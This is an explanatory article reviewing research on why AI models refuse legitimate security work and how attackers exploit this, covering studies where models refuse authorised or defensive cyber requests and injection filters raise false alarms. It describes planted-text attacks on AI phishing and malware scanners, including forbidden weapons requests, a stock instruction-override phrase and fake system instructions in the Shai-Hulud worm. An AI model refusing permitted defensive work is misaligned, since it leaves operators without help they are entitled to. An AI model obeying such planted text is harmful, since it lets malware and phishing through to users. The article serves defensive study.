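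Students who said their work was authorised were refused almost twice as often as those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because people also use them in jailbreaks.

The comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation that statements of permission accompany riskier requests without causing any refusals themselves. A student has more reason to mention permission when asking for a program that tries default passwords on every machine in a network than when asking for help reading a log. The comparison by vocabulary has the same problem. The researchers describe the requests with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but they compared different requests from different students, not two versions of the same one.

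To get closer to a cause, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests to remove the statements of authorisation while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 29 refusals to 18 by the same arithmetic as before. The one published example also changes some other wording. The description suggests that the researchers sent only the refused requests again. Models' responses vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. The researchers don't report sending the originals again, which would have shown how many.

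The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. That figure appears to be based on about ten conversations.

The data do support the more modest conclusion that, in these models, saying the work was authorised did not reliably prevent refusals. This matters for detectors because their system prompts usually contain such a statement. Campbell and colleagues warn that the statement could backfire in automated systems, which can't rephrase a request as a person would. However, they did not test system prompts, and a model may give more weight to an operator's instructions than to a claim in a user's message.

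A model also can't check such a claim, so it is hard to say what the model should do with it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The owner and an intruder preparing a break-in could word this request identically.

### Experiments that change one thing

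Two later studies avoided part of this problem by keeping the request the same and changing its surroundings.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in simple practice websites. Most models did well when the sites ran at a local address, which usually refers to a person's own machine. The researchers then made the same sites appear under the web addresses of real organisations in fields such as government and healthcare. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the address belonged to a real website and cited the US computer fraud law.

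This result shows that a detail in the material can determine whether a model refuses, even when the site is a harmless dummy, and that models from the same period can differ widely. It doesn't prove excessive caution, because refusing to attack what looks like a hospital's website is sensible.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put real questions from a security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. When asked clearly benign questions directly, the models answered fully in 199 of 200 cases. The models in the competition study all date from 2024, and this result suggests that refusals of plainly defensive questions have since become rare. The benign questions may also have been easier to recognise as benign than requests that students typed in a hurry during an attack.

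Questions with an unclear purpose had more varied outcomes. Of 400 attempts, 301 got a full answer and 76 a limited one. The models refused nine, and the provider blocked the other 14, all of them sent to two of the GPT-5.6 models. An operator who counted only refusals written by the model would have missed 14 of the 23 unanswered requests.

Those 400 attempts consisted of 50 questions put to each of the eight models. Yang and colleagues then repeated them with an invented exchange before each question, in which the assistant had refused the request twice. The share of full answers fell from 75% to 58%. When the assistant had agreed in the invented exchange instead, the share was 81%. An earlier refusal can make a model more cautious for the rest of a conversation, even if no filter scans the history again. The effect was very small for clearly benign questions, which the models still answered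 fully in 397 of 400 cases after the invented refusals.

### Weapons text and malware-like code

These studies all began with a person's request, but a detector's request hardly changes and only the file varies. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) is one of the few studies that varied the file. It mainly tested whether misleading names in a program would fool Claude Opus 4.6 when the model untangled obfuscated (scrambled) code. Along the way, Guzmán Lorenzo added various kinds of content to a harmless program that draws a network of connected points, and recorded whether the model refused.

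Guzmán Lorenzo tried three kinds of inert text, alone and together: wrong comments, legal threats, and text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Claude did not refuse, and dismissed the additions as unused code or as prompt injection.

By contrast, functions in readable code that resembled working malware, gathering passwords or composing ransom notes, led to refusals in all three runs on Opus 4.6 and all three on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Alarming names alone were not enough to cause refusals. When a function's name suggested password theft but its code only calculated a distance, Claude recognised it as ordinary geometry with an odd label.

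The samples are tiny. Guzmán Lorenzo tested each kind of inert text in a single session, and text that caused refusals half the time would have an even chance of causing none in one test. Three refusals out of three is better evidence, but a model that refused only 40% of the time would still produce that result about once in 16 attempts. One person also designed, ran and scored the tests. JFrog's June tests on a real malicious package did produce refusals, so the weapons result doesn't show that text about weapons is harmless to detectors.

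The results also reversed in one case, when Guzmán Lorenzo obfuscated the malware-like functions and Claude treated the file as a forensic puzzle and decoded all of it. This is weak evidence that obfuscated malware, which is the usual kind, causes fewer refusals, because it comes from one session in Claude Code, where the model can use tools. Claude also analyzed another obfuscated file, which combined the malware-like functions with misleading names, in a single Claude Code session. But when Guzmán Lorenzo sent that file through the API without tools, Opus 4.6 refused all five times. The tools may have made the difference, rather than the obfuscation.

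The operator's instructions also seemed to affect refusals. Opus 4.6 refused an obfuscated file without malware in all five runs when the request presented the job as security work, but in none of five when the request was only to deobfuscate the file.

Some of these may not have been refusals in the sense that matters for a detector. Guzmán Lorenzo counted them by searching the replies for terms including "malware", "compromised" and "do not run", so "This is malware, do not run it" would count as a refusal, although a detector's operator would consider it an excellent answer. Guzmán Lorenzo read ten of the replies and agreed with the count each time, but someone who wanted the code untangled might reasonably class a warning as a refusal. In another session, Claude labelled an entire file as malware and would not read further, which would have been enough for a detector even though it didn't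 untangle any of the code.

### Acoda and code that resists analysis

Some developers want models to refuse to analyse their programs because they may worry that a competitor will use a language model to copy them. Ordinary obfuscation is less effective against models than against people. Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Acoda*, built a tool that alters a program so that models misunderstand it or refuse to analyse it, while the program still runs as before.

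They began with a pilot on ten short Python programs, adding to each a dangerous-looking fragment that never runs and a warning about it. They then asked two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B, to analyse every program three times. Each model refused in some of its 30 runs, but fewer than half.

Rao and colleagues take this as evidence that code can trigger a model's safety training. But the text added in the pilot also told the model not to analyse the code, so a model that stopped may have been following that instruction, which would be prompt injection. A version without the instruction would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

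The finished tool tries different combinations of alterations and keeps the ones that work best. On 100 programs, randomly chosen alterations produced refusal rates of 26% for DeepSeek-Coder and 21% for CodeLlama, and the tool raised these to 70% and 84%. A third small model, CodeGemma, never refused. Rao and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training, but their main evidence is the lack of refusals. GPT-4o refused more than 40% of the altered programs, although the tool had not used it to prepare them.

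These rates include replies that the code was too difficult to untangle, so some of the "refusals" have nothing to do with safety. The larger models were generally harder to fool. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, identified one of the added fragments as irrelevant and left it out of its cleaned-up version.

Acoda is meant to protect legitimate code, but malware authors could also use it to keep a model from understanding their programs. The tests don't show how well it would work against a detector, because Rao and colleagues asked models to untangle and explain the code, and a detector can reach a correct verdict without doing either.

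### False alarms from injection filters

When an operator sets an injection filter to block, a false alarm leaves a harmless file without a verdict, just as a refusal does.

These filters learn from examples of attacks, in which certain words appear far more often than in ordinary text. A filter can therefore learn to flag text just because it contains those words, even if the text is harmless. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that each contain one, two or three such words.

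*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two current general safety classifiers, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, raised no false alarms on the harmless texts in NotInject. Other classifiers raise more false alarms as the number of suspicious words increases. Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

Longer discussions of security cause more trouble. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as software vulnerabilities and the design of AI safeguards. They took 872 from public collections and had the other 600 written to resemble attacks as closely as possible. As a baseline, they wrote a simple program that flags text containing known injection phrases. It flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the real attacks in a separate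 test set.

Trained classifiers were not clearly better on the harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of them, a widely used filter from ProtectAI flagged 21.6%, and DeBERTa-PI flagged 80.4%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, and the rates on everyday text would be lower. But a security detector may see a lot of text like this, because security tools and their documentation describe attacks.

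Making the filters less sensitive did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers and tried every possible alarm threshold. No threshold kept false alarms on the publicly collected prompts below 10% while maintaining good overall accuracy. In one run, their best classifier was confidently wrong about roughly a third of the harmless prompts, scoring them 0.9 or more out of 1. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but many remained on the publicly collected ones.

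False alarms depend at least as much on the type of text as on the filter. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 injection filters on the data that software tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and order records. Liu produced this data without any attack, so every alarm was false. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. Prompt Guard 2, which had flagged 15.2% of Shire and Kim's security prompts, flagged less than 1% of this data. ProtectAI's filter flagged 30% of the tool outputs in one set and 67% in another, but only about 1% of ordinary emails. PIGuard gave its highest possible injection score to a message confirming a password change.

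An operator therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate unless the test used the kind of material the detector will scan. A low rate doesn't guarantee good detection either. When Liu set the alarm threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of the planted instructions in one set of tool outputs, but only 10% in a test made of emails, tables and code.

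Training the main model to resist injection can cause similar mistakes. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained this way, with a method called StruQ, refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override". One of the texts explained how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a file. The sample is small, but the result gives developers a reason to test for new refusals whenever they strengthen a model against injection.

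Strong general models also wrongly flag some harmless pages when an operator asks them directly whether a page contains an injection. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the leading models. It flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless web pages, depending on how the researchers converted the pages to text. Even that rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 web pages a day and ten of them contain an injection. A model that catches all ten and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will raise about 410 alarms, about 400 of them false.

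## February 2026: the technique is named and tested on phishing detectors

A phishing page is a fake website, usually a copy of a company's login page, that steals the passwords people type into it. Koide, Nakano and Chiba published a phishing detector based on a language model in 2024. In *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), they named safety-policy triggering and measured how often it worked. They planted text in copies of well-known login pages and checked whether four language models still recognised the copies as phishing.

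In the cyber defence competition, every student's request was different, so it was hard to tell what had caused a refusal. Koide and colleagues kept the pages and the operator's request the same and changed only the planted text.

### Why visitors don't see the planted text

A website reaches the browser as HTML, code that describes a page's content and appearance. The browser uses this code to display the page, but visitors don't see the programmers' notes, search engine descriptions or hidden elements in it. A detector that reads the code reads these too.

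People also overlook much of what a browser does display, such as tiny or very faint print, and few study the web address. A model reads small print as readily as a headline. Koide and colleagues call this difference "perceptual asymmetry". It lets an attacker plant text for the detector without alarming the victim.

An operator could withhold the code and give the model only a screenshot, but the code contains useful evidence, such as where a form sends the password. Some models can also read faint text in a screenshot.

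### The five techniques

Koide and colleagues wrote 25 messages and sorted them into five techniques.

| Technique | What the planted text does | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate pretexting | Gives an innocent reason for the page, such as university research or security training | 5 |
| Role hijacking | Assigns the model a character who would judge the page badly, such as someone in a great hurry | 8 |
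| Safety-policy triggering | Asks for content that the model's safety rules forbid | 4 |
| Tool/function hijacking | Changes the form of the answer so that software can't read it, for example by asking for Esperanto | 5 |
| Content flooding/distraction | Demands a bulky or awkward answer, such as a full copy of the page's code | 3 |

Pretexting and role hijacking are mainly forms of verdict steering, because they try to make the model call the page harmless. The other three techniques work if the model's reply contains no verdict that the software can use.

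The four messages for safety-policy triggering asked for copyrighted material, violent song lyrics, help with making a nuclear weapon and a method of suicide. None of them had to mention phishing or the detector's instructions. The researchers observed that a successful message made the model either apologise and refuse the whole task or break off its analysis to give a safety warning, such as the number of a suicide prevention hotline. In both cases, the software got no verdict.

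### The test pages and prompts

The researchers copied the login pages of the ten brands that phishers imitated most in the second quarter of 2025, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and WhatsApp. They put one of the 25 messages in one of eight places on each copy, and covered every combination, which made 2,000 pages. Every page had a web address of random letters, a strong sign that it did not belong to the brand.

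They then gave each page's code, screenshot and address to four models:

- GPT-5 from OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service
- Grok 4 Fast from xAI, in its version without extended reasoning, through Azure AI Foundry
- Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, through Azure Databricks
- Gemma 3 27B from Google, a small open model, through Google Cloud

All the filters had their default settings. The results compare combinations of a model and a platform, so a gap between two models could partly reflect differences in their platforms' filters. The models all date from 2025 and are several generations old.

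The researchers tested each model on the pages with three prompts. The standard prompt asked whether the page was a phishing site, as someone might ask the assistant in a browser. The advanced prompt expanded the one from the researchers' 2024 detector and gave step-by-step instructions for checking the address, design and code. The third prompt was part of InjectDefuser, a defence the researchers designed for the study.

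Before planting any text, the researchers tested every model and prompt on the ten plain pages in five trials. Every answer was correct, so the planted text caused the later failures.

### How the study counts a success

The models had to answer in JSON, with a field that read "true" if the page was phishing. Koide and colleagues call the value of that field *y*. It can be true, false or null, and null covers every reply in which the value is missing or invalid. The attack success rate over *N* pages is

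ASR = (1/*N*) × (number of pages for which *y* ≠ true)

Every page in the test was phishing, so "true" was the only correct answer. A refusal, a blocked request or a reply in broken JSON counted as a win for the attacker, just like a verdict of "not phishing". In one reply, GPT-5 role-played a police dog, writing barking in the verdict field and then listing good evidence of phishing in its explanation. This also counted as a win for the attacker, because software reading the verdict field would not have found a verdict there.

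This way of counting suits a detector that fails open but overstates the risk for one that fails closed. Suppose a model calls 60 of 100 phishing pages malicious, calls 25 harmless and refuses to judge the other 15. The formula gives an attack success rate of 40%, but if the operator blocks every page without a verdict, only 25 get through. The published rates combine wrong verdicts with missing ones, so readers can't tell how much each operator would gain from failing closed.

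### Results for all techniques together

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Advanced | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Detailed instructions cut GPT-5's failures by about three quarters. They helped Llama 4 and Gemma 3 much less and made Grok 4 Fast worse. Koide and colleagues suggest that Grok failed to prioritize its instructions correctly and treated the planted text as part of its task. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 failed on five of the 2,000 pages, while Llama 4 still failed on 1,233. Llama 4 resisted the planted text less well than Gemma 3 with all three prompts, although it is larger and scores higher on standard benchmarks.

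The researchers regard their rates as lower bounds for attacks that imitate less familiar brands, because the models often know the real addresses of famous companies. That reasoning is sound for verdict steering, where strong evidence of phishing helps a model resist a false claim, but it is less convincing for refusals. A model that stops at a forbidden request never weighs the address, so trigger text may work just as well when the fake is more obvious.

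### How often trigger text worked

Putting each of four messages in eight places on ten brands' pages produced 320 pages with trigger text. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 failed on 51 of them (15.9%) and Llama 4 failed on 270 (84.4%).

Safety-policy triggering was the least effective of the five techniques against GPT-5. The model failed on 746 of the 1,680 pages that used the other four (44%), and legitimate pretexting alone fooled it 58.3% of the time. Koide and colleagues write that GPT-5 largely ignored the forbidden requests.

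They correctly call Llama 4 highly vulnerable to safety-policy triggering, but it failed just as often on the pages with other planted text (1,423 of 1,680, or 85%), many of which contained nothing forbidden. Llama 4 may have followed the planted instructions instead of refusing, since a model that starts reciting song lyrics also returns no verdict. The 84.4% is therefore not a refusal rate. Some of those failures were refusals or safety warnings, but the published figures don't show how many.

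With InjectDefuser, GPT-5's rate for this technique was 0.0%. GPT-5 failed on five pages in total, so even if all five had contained trigger text, the rate would have been only 1.6%.

No failures in 320 attempts sounds like very strong evidence, but those attempts used only four messages. The brand made little difference to the results. To check this, the researchers calculated Cramér's *V*, a measure of how strongly two things are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With two outcomes and ten brands, the formula reduces to

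*V* = √(χ² / *N*)

where χ² (chi-squared) grows as the brands' results move away from what equal success rates would produce, and *N* is 2,000. The values were only about 0.10 to 0.15. Ten brands' pages with the same message in the same place are thus closer to ten repeats of one test than to ten separate tests. A fifth message on another forbidden subject could have given a quite different result.

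### What the default filters did

Azure's default content filter scanned every prompt, but it can't have consistently blocked any of the four messages, including the one about suicide, which seems to match the filter's categories best because they include self-harm. Each message appeared on 80 of the 320 pages. If the filter had blocked one of them every time, GPT-5 would have failed on at least 80 pages (25%), but it failed on only 51.

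With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 failed five times, each time by replying in malformed JSON, according to Koide and colleagues. A blocked prompt produces an error and no reply, so the filter blocked none of the 2,000 pages, although 80 of them contained requests for a method of suicide and another 80 contained requests for help with a nuclear weapon. The filter may give a short request a lower score when a whole web page surrounds it. The same pages had gone through the same filter with the standard prompt, so the model itself probably caused most of the 51 failures there.

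That is reassuring for operators who use this filter, but it doesn't apply to other providers. A classifier trained specifically to find requests about weapons or hacking could react much more strongly to the same page.

A second experiment produced filter errors as well as refusals. The researchers put short messages in the web address and left the pages unchanged. They combined five messages, four parts of the address and ten brands to make 200 cases. One message was a well-known injection phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

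With the standard prompt, GPT-5 refused all 40 addresses that contained the phrase and judged the other 160 correctly. It apologised in ordinary text, which suggests a trained refusal rather than a filter. GPT-5 usually continued when a page asked for help with suicide or a nuclear weapon, but it refused every time it saw this phrase, which is not dangerous in itself, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need alarming content to cause a refusal.

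On Grok 4 Fast, the phrase triggered a filter, and the software received an error labelling the request a jailbreak attempt. xAI makes Grok, but Microsoft's default safety policies apply to all models on Foundry except audio models, so customers who choose another company's model still get Microsoft's filters. Grok's overall failure rate in this experiment was 33.5%, mainly because of the filter errors. The other failures included false verdicts on addresses presented as having a security purpose.

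Longer prompts nearly eliminated both problems. With the advanced prompt, GPT-5 failed on two of the 200 addresses and Grok on four, although 40 addresses still contained the phrase. The filter on Grok must have let at least 36 of those through. Evidently, a filter that scores the operator's instructions and the suspicious material together can reach a different result when only the instructions change. The study does not explain why, but the security instructions may have made the phrase look like a quotation, or the extra text may have diluted it. With InjectDefuser, whose prompt warns about injection, Grok's failure rate rose again, to 8%.

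GPT-5's improvement contrasts with the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, where describing a job as security work led to more refusals. The models and tasks were different, so an operator would have to test a prompt on the model it uses.

Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models, made no mistakes with any of the prompts in this experiment. It identified the planted phrase in the address and still gave the correct verdict, which evidently doesn't require a very capable model.

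### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser surrounds the model with three kinds of protection and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The first is a more careful prompt. The software places the page's code between two markers that contain a random identifier, new for each page. An attacker can plant a fake end marker so that the text after it seems to come from the operator, but can't guess the identifier. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as untrusted, to ignore any instructions there, and not to excuse a suspicious page because of claims of research, training or urgency. The prompt also gives the web address split into parts, so that the model can easily identify the domain the page really belongs to.

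The second part looks up the brand. A small model identifies the company the page claims to represent from the page's title and description. The software then searches a database for that company's genuine domains and adds them to the prompt. If a page imitates Microsoft's login page but its address is a string of random letters, the main model can compare that address with Microsoft's genuine domains without having to recall them.

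Finally, the software checks that the reply is valid JSON with all the required fields, no unexpected ones, the right data types and values within the permitted range. It repairs small faults and marks serious ones, such as a missing field, as possible prompt injection.

None of these parts is designed specifically to prevent refusals, which can happen even when the model ignores the planted instructions, but GPT-5's failures on trigger text fell from 51 pages to none. The clear description of the job may explain much of this drop, since the advanced prompt, which had no random markers or list of domains, had already ended nearly all the refusals over web addresses. Koide and colleagues did not test the parts separately because they considered them too dependent on one another, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

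The defence is cheap to run. On GPT-5, it added at least 573 tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) per page, which cost about $0.00072, or roughly $72 a day for 100,000 pages. It took 3.08 of the 14.65 seconds that the system spent on an average page.

### False alarms and other weaknesses of the defence

All 2,000 test pages were phishing pages, so a detector that called every page phishing would score perfectly. The test therefore can't measure how often InjectDefuser would wrongly flag a legitimate site.

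Koide and colleagues recognise that their defence could cause such false alarms, because strong warnings about injection can make a model treat ordinary messages on genuine sites as suspicious. They included the list of genuine domains partly to correct for this, since a matching address is good evidence that a site is real. But the list helps only with the brands it contains, and they filled it with the brands in their own dataset. Anyone using the system in practice would need a much larger list and have to keep it up to date.

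The reply check can also recognise malformed JSON as a possible attack, yet GPT-5's five malformed replies still counted as successes for the attacker. An operator who blocked every page that produced such a reply would have stopped all five. Koide and colleagues acknowledge that treating failures as malicious would neutralise attacks that trigger a content filter, but warn that ordinary system faults would then block legitimate sites. They leave open whether such a strict policy is practical.

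The prompt also has a small inconsistency. The model is supposed to answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, but the verdict field accepts only true or false, so a model that answers "unknown" may produce a reply that the software can't use.

The researchers also fixed the planted messages in advance, and wrote them without assuming any knowledge of the detector's prompt. That is realistic for a first attempt, but a determined attacker would watch what failed and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks tuned to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most succeeded over 90% of the time. InjectDefuser's 0.3% on GPT-5 was measured on 25 particular messages, and an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better.

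### Real phishing sites and emails

Many phishing detectors divide the work into steps, and an error in one step can cause errors in the later ones. Koide and colleagues tested two such steps, based on the systems PhishLLM, KnowPhish and PhishAgent. In one, a model decides whether a page asks for a password, and in the other it names the brand. On 40 altered pages, GPT-5 got the password question wrong eight times and the brand wrong five times. Llama 4 made ten mistakes on the password question and one on the brand.

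The planted text in that experiment contained false claims or requests for strange forms of answer, so the experiment didn't directly test forbidden requests. According to the abstract of the paper's October 2026 revision, models were also vulnerable on real phishing sites, but the abstract doesn't break that result down by technique. The rates given above for forbidden requests all come from pages the researchers built.

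They also searched urlscan.io, a public service that records website scans, for malicious pages containing typical injection phrases. They found no clear example and concluded that attackers were not yet using the method widely. The search would have missed most trigger text of the kind they had tested, because a request for weapons instructions doesn't need to contain an injection phrase.

It also covered only websites, although phishers had already tried prompt injection in email. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes a message from August 2025 that warned of an expiring password and contained hidden text meant to confuse automated analysis.

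Scholten and Filar (2026), of the email security company Sublime, describe a later campaign in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. The emails offered the victim a shared document and linked to a page that stole passwords. Far below the visible message, the attacker had added text made to look like data from a web browser and written in the first person, as if by the AI itself. Scholten and Filar believe the attacker meant this text to make a scanner overlook the link. Sublime's detector flagged the emails as malicious, partly because of the hidden text.

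Almost all the prompt injections that Sublime had seen in real emails by June 2026 were meant to get the email classified as benign. This suggests phishers seldom aimed for refusals, but Sublime is only one vendor and can count only the attacks it notices.

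## June 2026: a software-package worm carries text meant to stop AI scanners

Most of the phishing emails that Sublime saw were meant to get a benign verdict. In June 2026, security companies found text that seemed meant to trigger a refusal instead. It was in Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next) that spreads through npm and PyPI, the registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

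### What the worm does

When a developer installs or runs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for passwords and access tokens (codes that let software log in without a password). Raj (2026) analysed one version for the software-security company Endor Labs in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. That version looked for keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts, SSH keys (which give access to other computers), the contents of password managers, and keys for AI coding tools. The worm encrypts what it finds so that only the attacker can read it, then uploads it to public GitHub repositories.

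If a victim publishes packages, the worm uses their stolen tokens to release infected versions, which then infect the people who install them. It also copies itself to other computers over SSH and adds files to the victim's code projects, so a colleague who opens an infected project in Claude Code or the editor VS Code can run the worm without installing anything.

StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, found that the worm could obtain valid certificates stating that an infected package came from its usual publisher's build system. The worm also installed a service that kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner cancelled the token, the service deleted the owner's files.

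According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, the worm first hit npm in September 2025. Later versions are called Miasma and Hades. Most companies use "Hades" for the attacks on PyPI in June 2026, although Zscaler also uses it for an attack on npm in May.

Zscaler attributes the earlier attacks to a group called TeamPCP. On 12 May 2026, the group published the worm's full source code and reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. Zscaler is therefore less certain who carried out the later attacks, and whoever added the planted text may have no connection to TeamPCP.

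In early June, Microsoft (2026) identified 32 infected npm packages published under the name of Red Hat's cloud services. The Hacker News (2026) then reported 37 infected files from 19 packages on PyPI. More infected packages followed on 8 June, including six for bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data) that the attackers published in under a minute.

The software-security company Socket had counted 471 infected releases from 143 packages across the whole campaign by the time it published *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. Of these releases, 411 were on npm and 60 on PyPI. The total doesn't show how many contained text for AI scanners. Zscaler lists no such text in the Red Hat attack and dates the text's introduction to 8 June.

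### Two accounts of the planted text

Although the Hades packages are for Python, the worm is a JavaScript program in a separate file. Socket found that this file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and content that AI safety rules forbid. According to Raj, the comment was a fake classified briefing that filled the first 99 lines, and the worm's code began on line 101. The briefing contained a claim that the model's safety rules no longer applied, followed by a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

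Comments never run, so the text had no effect on the worm. Socket concluded that it was aimed at AI tools, and that a carelessly built scanner might refuse, become confused or settle on a classification before reaching the malware. Socket stressed that the text does not help against tools that match known patterns or analyse the code's structure.

The file Raj examined was about 5.4 million bytes long, or about 1.3 million tokens at a typical four characters per token. Many models can't read that much at once, so a scanner using one of them would have to split the file or leave some of it out.

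StepSecurity described a different kind of text, an example of verdict steering rather than safety-policy triggering. In its account, the file began with instructions for any model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a favourable report.

StepSecurity and Raj both describe version 0.8.101 of a machine-learning package called ensmallen, but their accounts are hard to reconcile. StepSecurity found the code that starts the worm in one of the package's readable Python files. Raj found that file unchanged and, like Socket, traced the start to a compiled component. StepSecurity and Raj also report different forms of encryption.

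StepSecurity may therefore have examined a file from another package in the campaign and assumed that all the packages carried the same one. Zscaler does list two versions of the JavaScript file. StepSecurity may also have summarised the fake system instructions too loosely.

The evidence for trigger text is stronger than the evidence for verdict steering. Socket, Endor Labs and JFrog each described text meant to set off safety rules, and Cohen notes that JFrog's sample contained no request for a benign verdict. Zscaler's article reports verdict steering, but it relies on StepSecurity's description and screenshot, so it isn't a second independent account.

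### JFrog's comparison of models

On 15 June, Cohen published the most informative test of how models responded to the worm. JFrog's sample came from an npm package that supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe the kinds of data a program uses. The sample began with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, followed by the obfuscated malware.

The JFrog team gave the same file to several models through chatbots, direct API requests, the programming agent Claude Code, and Ollama, a program that runs open models on the user's computer.

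| Model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested, including chat and Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chat | Identified the malware |
| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| ChatGPT | Not specified | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Not specified | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | Local | Identified the malware and the planted text |

Cohen concludes that the results depended almost entirely on whether a filter ran before the analysis, not on which model was smarter. The point about model intelligence is convincing, because an open model on an ordinary computer answered correctly when Claude gave no answer.

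Only the local Qwen certainly ran without a provider's filter. OpenAI also filters its services, yet ChatGPT completed the task, so the presence of a filter alone doesn't explain the results. Filters also differ in what they block and how they treat a suspicious file submitted for analysis.

Gemini's block over the API is surprising because the adjustable filters on that service are off by default for recent models. One of the permanent protections may have caused the block, or JFrog may have used an older model or different settings. The error code would have helped narrow down the cause, but Cohen doesn't give it.

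Cohen also gives no model versions, exact prompts or number of attempts, so the difference between Gemini's two results is hard to interpret. If Gemini blocked this file half the time in both chat and the API, one attempt through each would still give different results half the time. Ten attempts through each would have been much more informative.

The test's most important omission is a control, a copy of the file with the planted text removed. Without one, the test can't show how many of the blocks the weapons text caused, because the malware alone might have caused some of them. In April, Guzmán Lorenzo had seen Claude refuse readable code that resembled malware but contained no text about weapons. If Claude would have blocked the worm anyway, the attackers gained nothing against Claude by adding the text.

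### The analysis that disappeared

In some of the blocked replies, Cohen's team saw the filter erase an analysis of the malware that the model had already begun. This is good evidence that the model could process the request for weapons and continue its analysis, without helping with weapons or refusing to work. A trained refusal would not have erased an answer that was going well.

The observation doesn't show whether the file or the reply triggered the filter. The reply discussed malware and quoted or described a request for weapons, which might have triggered an output filter. Alternatively, an input filter might still have been checking the file when the model started writing, in which case the provider would have stopped the reply halfway through because of the file.

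An operator would want to know whether an input filter or an output filter stopped the scan, because asking for a one-word verdict instead of a full explanation might avoid triggering an output filter but would not affect an input filter. The operator could help tell the two apart by removing the planted text from copies of the file and asking for replies of different lengths.

Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that an X user asked Claude Fable to scan the file and got a notice that the chat had been paused. Aphyr had seen the same kind of notice when Claude read a page containing Anthropic's test string. The X user's test supports JFrog's result for Claude in chat, but it was a single attempt, and the article calls it unscientific. The article also says dedicated malware scanners are likely to have more suitable settings than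 a general chatbot.

### Why Claude had not reacted in April

JFrog's result seems to contradict Guzmán Lorenzo's test, published two months earlier, in which weapons text in a harmless program did not make Claude Opus 4.6 refuse. That test was a single session, so chance might explain part of the disagreement, but the two tests also differed in several ways.

The access route alone can't explain the different results, because both occurred in Claude Code. Guzmán Lorenzo ran the weapons test there, and JFrog's file was blocked there as well as elsewhere. The way a person reaches a model can still matter, since it may determine the settings, hidden instructions and filters.

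A filter is the best-supported explanation for JFrog's blocks. Cohen saw analyses disappear partway through, and the X user received a notice from the chat service instead of an answer from the model. Anthropic confirms in a support article that separate classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for, among other things, help with building malware. A filter would explain how Claude could analyse the file and still return nothing, but not why the same thing didn't happen in April.

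The model version could explain that. Guzmán Lorenzo tested Opus 4.6, while the X user tested Fable. According to Anthropic's support article, when the classifiers block a request on Fable, an Opus model may answer it instead. The explanation would fit both results well if JFrog used Fable, but would fail if it used Opus 4.6. Cohen refers only to "Claude", so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

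The effects of the model version and the filter are also hard to separate, because a provider can change both at once. Someone who switches from Opus to Fable gets a different model and different classifiers, so more refusals with Fable wouldn't show that the model itself is more likely to refuse.

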